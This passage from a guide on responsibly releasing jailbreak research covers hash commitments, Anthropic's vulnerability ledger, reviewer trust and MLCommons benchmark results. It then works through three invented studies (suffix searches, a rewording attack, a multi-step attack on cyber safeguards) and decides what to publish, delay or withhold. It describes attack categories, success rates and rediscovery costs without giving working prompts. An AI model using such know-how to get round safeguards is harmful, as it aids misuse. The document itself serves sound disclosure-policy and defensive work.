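6. When it is safe, they publish the file and the salt. Anyone can hash the salted file and compare the result with the published hash.

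The salt stops an attacker from working out the contents of a short file by guessing. If a team published the unsalted hash of a single prompt, for example, anyone could hash every entry in JailbreakDB within seconds and look for a match.

A match between a file and its hash proves that the file existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the prompts worked or that the model, rather than the researchers, wrote the answers. Researchers could also publish hashes of 50 files and reveal only the one that turned out well, so readers need to know how many hashes a team has published and what became of each file.

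For hosted models, the file usually comes out too late for anyone to test the prompts. An outside group can test them before the fix and publish its results with the hash of the file it tested. When the file comes out, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that the group tested the same prompts.

Researchers can also hash each prompt separately, with its own salt, so that they can reveal some for spot checks and keep the rest secret. Suppose a team commits to 200 prompts, and 20 of them don't work. A reviewer who picks 20 at random to test has only about an 11% chance of missing all the bad ones.

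### Anthropic's hashes for unpatched vulnerabilities

Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale for software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for general release. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations access, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. They therefore described several of them without naming the software, and admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published SHA-3 hashes of documents containing the details and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

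One hash covers a flaw in an unnamed program that runs virtual machines. A since-published flaw in Firecracker, one such program, fits the description, but readers would need to hash the original document to confirm the match. They would also need the right version of SHA-3, since the April hash is 224 bits long and Anthropic's later ones are 512. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* specifies the later format, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces.

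By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 hashes in a public ledger. Each entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after notifying the software's maintainers, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger with a label, which makes it harder to hide commitments that turn out badly.

The dates in the ledger are less reliable. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash, so a date doesn't prove that the file existed then. Proving that requires a copy of the ledger that an outsider saved at the time.

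Critics had wanted more than hashes. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the model's 244-page system card had no list of vulnerabilities, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. Anthropic has since published much of this. Six outside security firms reproduce findings before Anthropic reports them. By November, they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Dozens of the flaws have public records that name the software.

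This evidence came from outside testing and later disclosure. The hashes only prevented Anthropic from changing its claims before disclosure. The outside testing also had limits, because Anthropic hired the firms and sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the same independent check.

Jailbreak researchers can copy the ledger, but it would be less useful to them. People can usually get an old version of a program and test a revealed exploit on it, which they can't do with a hosted model that has changed. It is also much easier to tell whether a program crashed than whether an answer was harmful.

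### The problem of trusting the reviewer

The main objection to restricted review is that readers who doubt the researchers must trust a reviewer, often one the researchers chose, instead of examining the evidence themselves. If the files are public, sceptics can check them without anyone's permission.

When everything is public, someone the researchers would never have invited to check their work may find a mistake. Knowing that anyone might look also encourages the researchers to be careful. Openness has these benefits even though few readers rerun anything and most rely on other people's checks.

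The reviewers can have opposing interests. A developer whose model did badly has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and so does a competitor of a developer whose model did well. If both see the evidence and neither finds a serious error, readers don't have to trust either of them very much. MLCommons says that affected organizations should get controlled access to detailed evidence, and it gave the developers of all eight models 14 days' notice before publishing.

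Reviewers can also earn trust by publishing a signed report. It should state who chose them, who paid them, which files they saw, what they reran and what went wrong. They can disclose all of this without revealing any prompts.

By this standard, the objection is fair for the first version of the MLCommons benchmark. Readers know only that an unnamed member looked at the attack code. The paper's authors include people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and two of the eight models are Google's. Nothing suggests these ties affected the results, but they are a good reason to name the reviewer.

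Outsiders can still test the general findings. The eight models are open-weight, and the pool of requests, the categories of attack and the scoring rules are public. MLCommons reports that role-play and template attacks got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while attacks that encoded or slightly altered the request got them 12% to 15% of the time. A team could choose its own attacks from each category and see whether the same pattern appears, but it couldn't confirm the 18.65% figure.

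Some of the secrecy could also be temporary. Once MLCommons retires a set of prompts, it no longer matters whether developers train on them. If MLCommons published hashes of the prompts and answers now, it could release most of the files after retiring the set, and readers could check both the original results and the reviewers' work. It would still have to withhold prompts that get seriously dangerous help from open-weight models.

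## Three release decisions worked through

The three studies below and all their figures are invented. They show how a team can get from rough estimates to a decision about each artifact. As before, withholding an artifact forces an attacker to rebuild it or find a substitute, whichever takes less effort.

| | Suffix study | Rewording study | Cyber study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Costly automatic search, run on two open-weight models | Simple rewording of the request | Multi-step attack on one developer's cyber safeguards |
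| Success rate | 74% of 100 requests on the open-weight models; two of the ten suffixes also work on 12% of requests to a hosted model | 61% of 200 requests, averaged over 14 models | 34 of 40 cyberattack tasks (85%) |
| Cost of rediscovery | $6,000 of GPU time per suffix | 10 minutes for a colleague who had read only the paper's title | 12 hours from the full paper; a colleague with a redacted copy gave up after 80 |
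| Best substitute | Free on the open-weight models, $5,000 on the hosted one | A public prompt that works on 52% of the same requests | None found after $20,000 of attempts |
| Developers affected | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Time to patch | Two weeks for the hosted model, never for downloaded copies | 30 days for three developers, 90 for two more, no date for one, never for downloaded copies of the other two's models | 75 days, by the developer's estimate |

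*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) studies attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. A short table in the paper sorts its artifacts into public, gated and not released. The tables here use the same categories and add a reason for each entry, so that a reviewer who disagrees can see which estimate to challenge.

### A costly search on open-weight models

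Withholding the eight suffixes that work only on the open-weight models would achieve almost nothing, because attackers don't need a suffix to misuse a model they have downloaded.

The other two suffixes also work on a hosted model. The team found them in ten runs of the search, so an attacker with the code would need about five runs, or $30,000, to find another. The $5,000 substitute is cheaper, so withholding these two suffixes adds about $5,000 to an attacker's costs.

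| Artifact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, success rates, description and algorithm | Publish | Defenders need them, and an attacker still has to pay for the search |
| Code | Publish | It saves replicators weeks, and the search costs the same with or without it |
| Eight suffixes that work only on the open-weight models | Publish | Attackers have a free alternative |
| Two suffixes that also work on the hosted model | Delay until they and simple variants fail there | They would save an attacker $5,000, and the developer expects to block them in two weeks |
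| Model answers | Gate | Replicators need them for rescoring; anyone with a published suffix can produce similar ones, so a light check is enough |

Other researchers can rerun eight of the ten suffixes on the original models for as long as copies of those models exist. An outside group would have to test the other two suffixes before the fix to confirm the 12% on the hosted model.

This decision depends on the search continuing to require substantial computing resources. *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache* (Wang, Fu et al., 2026), by a different team from the one behind UniAttack, reports a way to run such searches in about 40% less time and with about half the peak memory, at the same success rate. The time saving is relative to a search that reuses none of its earlier computation, while the memory saving is relative to one that reuses it in the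 standard way. A team that already uses the standard method would therefore save memory but little time.

Even the full 40% would reduce the cost of five runs from $30,000 to $18,000. The $5,000 substitute would still be cheaper, so the decision would stand. Bringing five runs below $5,000 would take four successive 40% reductions.

Liao and Sun's suffix generator was about 1,200 times as fast as the original search. If the search in this invented example sped up by the same factor, five runs would cost about $25, and withholding two suffixes while publishing the code would be pointless. The team would have to delay the code as well.

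### A simple rewording that works on most models

The colleague rebuilt this attack from the paper's title, so the team can't redact the method without hiding what the paper is about. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank proposal for the US government, would rate jailbreaks partly by "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce them. It treats an openly published prompt as more widely available than an openly published technique. In the rewording study, turning the technique into a prompt takes only ten minutes.

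The main choice left is how long to wait. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, a guide to coordinating disclosure among several vendors, warns that a coordinator is almost certain either to miss somebody or to keep vendors who are ready waiting for the rest. In the rewording study, three of the eight developers would have a fix by day 30 and two more by day 90, and waiting for all eight would mean never publishing. The team settles on 30 days, because waiting another 60 would only keep attackers from a technique that beats a public one by nine percentage points.

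| Artifact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, success rates and description | Delay 30 days | Three developers can fix the weakness first |
| Template and code | Delay 30 days | Anyone who reads the description can write them in ten minutes |
| The 200 reworded requests | Delay 30 days | Replicators need them for an exact rerun, and attackers can write their own |
| Model answers | Gate, and withhold any that are dangerous in themselves | They stay useful after a fix |

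*ADVERSA* also dealt with a well-known weakness but made nearly the opposite choices, withholding its prompts and giving no notice. In the rewording study, withholding the prompts would delay an attacker by ten minutes and prevent replicators from repeating the test. Giving notice would take the team eight emails, and developers who know about the weakness in general may not realise that their newest model has it.

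Replicators could confirm nearly everything. They could repeat the test on the open-weight models at any time, but they would need to test the hosted ones soon.

Suppose instead that the best public prompt worked on only 4% of the requests. The idea would then be new, and an attacker would have nothing comparable until the description came out. On day 30, the team would publish only the finding and the success rates, under a title that doesn't give away the method. It would withhold the rest until day 90, when five developers should have a fix. If the answers gave serious help with weapons, day 90 might still be too early, because nobody can patch the downloaded copies.

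### A multi-step attack on one developer's cyber safeguards

Redaction does work for the cyber study. One engineer rebuilt the attack from the full paper in 12 hours, but another who had the redacted copy made no progress in 80.

The attack is also serious. A downloadable model without safeguards completed only 9 of the 40 tasks, and 30 of the attack's 34 successful answers worked without correction. Answer quality matters because, on Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if an attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad ones.

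Most of the 34 tasks are routine, but four could help someone disable hospital or power systems. MLCommons had to make a similar judgement about its own results. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, it treated every disclosure as irreversible, assessed its materials by their worst realistic harm rather than their typical harm, and considered whether attackers mainly lack information or physical resources. In the cyber study, attackers mainly lack information, which a working prompt would supply, so the team bases its decision on the four dangerous tasks.

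| Artifact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the team has reported a jailbreak | Publish within a week | Customers learn that a problem exists, and attackers learn very little |
| Success rates, judge and a general account of the weakness | Delay to day 90, then publish with or without a fix | The failed 80-hour rebuild suggests that this much is safe |
| Algorithm, code, templates and working prompts | Gate for the developer and two outside testing groups; delay publication until the attack and its variants fail | With the full method, rebuilding takes 12 hours |
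| Model answers | Withhold from everyone except the developer and the testers | A fix doesn't make them less dangerous |

The early announcement follows a practice at Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in other companies' software. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details.

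Project Zero also offers a 14-day extension to vendors who commit to a fix within that time. According to its policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated), vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension by July 2025. The extension was therefore enough for four fifths of the flaws that missed the 90-day deadline, which is a good reason to offer the same extension to the developer in the cyber study.

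Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw hardly helps attackers, because its reports usually cover one part of an attack and the rest takes skill and time. That reasoning applies to the general account in the cyber study, but not to the templates, which somebody could use as they stand. Project Zero also publishes the technical details when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw. The team shouldn't do that with these templates, because the hospitals would still be unprotected.

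Readers of the public paper can check the arithmetic and judge whether the scoring rules are sensible, but they have to rely on the two outside groups for evidence that the attack worked. Suppose each group reruns 10 of the 40 tasks, chosen at random. If the attack worked on only 20 tasks, a group would have about a 3% chance of seeing 8 or more successes. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in multi-stage AI systems, shares its restricted files with peer-review venues and affected providers. Outside testers are worth adding because peer reviewers may not rerun anything and the provider has an interest in the result.

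The decision would change if a new downloadable model completed 33 of the 40 tasks without any jailbreak. Attackers could then use that model for free instead, so withholding the templates would mainly hinder researchers trying to replicate the results. The team could publish everything except the answers, and would decide whether to release those based on what they contain.

### A release statement for the cyber study

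Suppose the team reported the jailbreak on 1 March 2027, so that the 90-day deadline fell on 30 May. The developer announced a fix on 15 May, but some variants still worked. The paper could include this statement:

> We are publishing our success rates, scoring rules and a general account of the weakness. We are withholding the detailed method, code, templates, working prompts and model answers from the public. The attack gave usable help with serious cyberattacks, and an engineer who had only our general account could not rebuild it in 80 hours. The developer has had all our files since 1 March 2027. After its fix of 15 May, 3 of our 20 variants still worked on 28 May. We will publish the method, code, templates and prompts within 14 days of a retest in which the original attack and all 20 variants fail. Until then we will review this decision every three months, starting on 30 August 2027,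 and post the outcome. We do not plan to publish the model answers. Two outside groups each reran 10 random tasks before the fix, and their signed reports accompany this paper. Other researchers can apply for access through a shared mailbox. Someone outside our team decides on applications and replies within 10 working days. We have published a hash of the full archive. We would publish sooner if somebody else released an equivalent attack, or if a freely available model could do the same tasks without a jailbreak. We would wait longer if the attack also worked on another developer's model.

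A real statement would also name the testing groups, the person who decides on applications and the address to write to.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models open-weight release decisions, recommends a fuller memorandum that lists each group the decision affects and estimates its chances of getting the capability with and without the restriction. The team could keep these estimates in its own files, which would make it easier to tell at a review whether anything had changed.

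### How Appendix J compares

Wang, Fu and colleagues set out their own release terms in Appendix J of the paper on faster suffix searches.

| Question | Statement for the cyber study | Appendix J |
|---|---|---|
| What do the researchers withhold? | Method, code, templates, prompts and answers | Complete attack programs and harmful prompt sets |
| From whom? | Everyone except the developer, the testers and approved applicants | Everyone; the acceleration code goes to users who acknowledge an acceptable-use policy |
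| Why? | Usable help with serious cyberattacks | Lower computing costs might also help misuse |
| Until when? | A successful retest, with a review every three months | No date |
| Who can check? | Two testing groups and approved applicants | No outside checker |
| What would change the decision? | Three listed events | Nothing listed |

The gaps in Appendix J matter less than they would for a new attack. At the GPU price assumed earlier, searching for a separate suffix for each request cost about $2.44, so an attacker who never gets the code misses a 40% saving, or about a dollar per request. The attack programs that the code speeds up are already public, and the 50 test requests come from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

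Wang and colleagues gave peer reviewers a package with scripts for the main experiments, but the public version will contain only the acceleration code. Other researchers could probably use that code to check the claimed savings, although they would have to connect it to the attack programs themselves.

The terms could still be clearer. They don't specify whether a person reviews each user or users get access with a click. They also cite Zou and colleagues' suffix search as a precedent for responsible release, although that code was public from the start. Two more sentences could name someone to handle access problems and set a date to reconsider the gate.

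### What to watch after publication

Someone has to maintain a restriction. Google Project Zero keeps a public tracker listing the vendor, product and deadline for each flaw it reported in 2025, and plans to update it weekly until vendors have fixed them all. A jailbreak team could keep a similar page listing each artifact it has withheld, the reason and the next review date. Reviewing the list monthly for the first six months, and after each major model release, would probably be enough.

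**Public reimplementations.** The team should search code repositories and attack libraries for the paper's title and the attack's name, then test any versions it finds on an open-weight control and on the affected models. If a public version works about as well as the team's own, withholding the original no longer hinders attackers, but it leaves replicators with a copy that may not be faithful. The team should then release its version, unless the developer is about to deploy a fix. If the public version works badly, the team shouldn't correct it publicly, because that would disclose the missing parts.

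**Unanswered access requests.** A shared mailbox can fail without anybody noticing, so a colleague at another institution should send a test request every few months. The team can also count how many applicants have waited longer than the promised 10 working days. If it keeps missing that target, it should have someone else handle requests or make the less dangerous files public. In the suffix study, for example, it could publish most of the model answers without much risk.

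**A patch that fails on variants.** When a fix is incomplete, Project Zero sends the details to the vendor and adds them to its existing report, even if that report is already public, according to SecurityWeek. Doing the same with a jailbreak could put a working prompt online. The team should send the variants to the developer privately and publish only the test date and how many variants worked. It should also propose a new deadline, because the developer may otherwise consider the matter closed. If the team has already released the template, it can't take it back, and the most useful step is to tell the developer quickly.

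**The reason for a restriction may lapse** if the developer retires the affected model or a freely available one catches up with it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends a new review when new foreign model weights appear, running costs fall sharply, someone removes a model's safeguards or a developer fails to deploy a promised protection. The first three usually weaken the case for secrecy, but a missing protection may strengthen the case for withholding the templates and make it more urgent to warn customers.

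Sometimes the original reason for withholding results was weaker than it seemed. MLCommons expected its results on child sexual exploitation to need especially careful handling, but child-safety experts said that separate results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons now expects to publish those results in future releases. Other teams could also ask the people who would use their withheld data whether releasing it would help.

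Restrictions also tend to last because nobody has to justify keeping them. For most artifacts, the team can let each restriction expire on its review date unless someone renews it in writing. That would be reckless for dangerous model answers, or for templates that get severely harmful help from an open-weight model, because a missed reminder could cause a release that nobody can undo.
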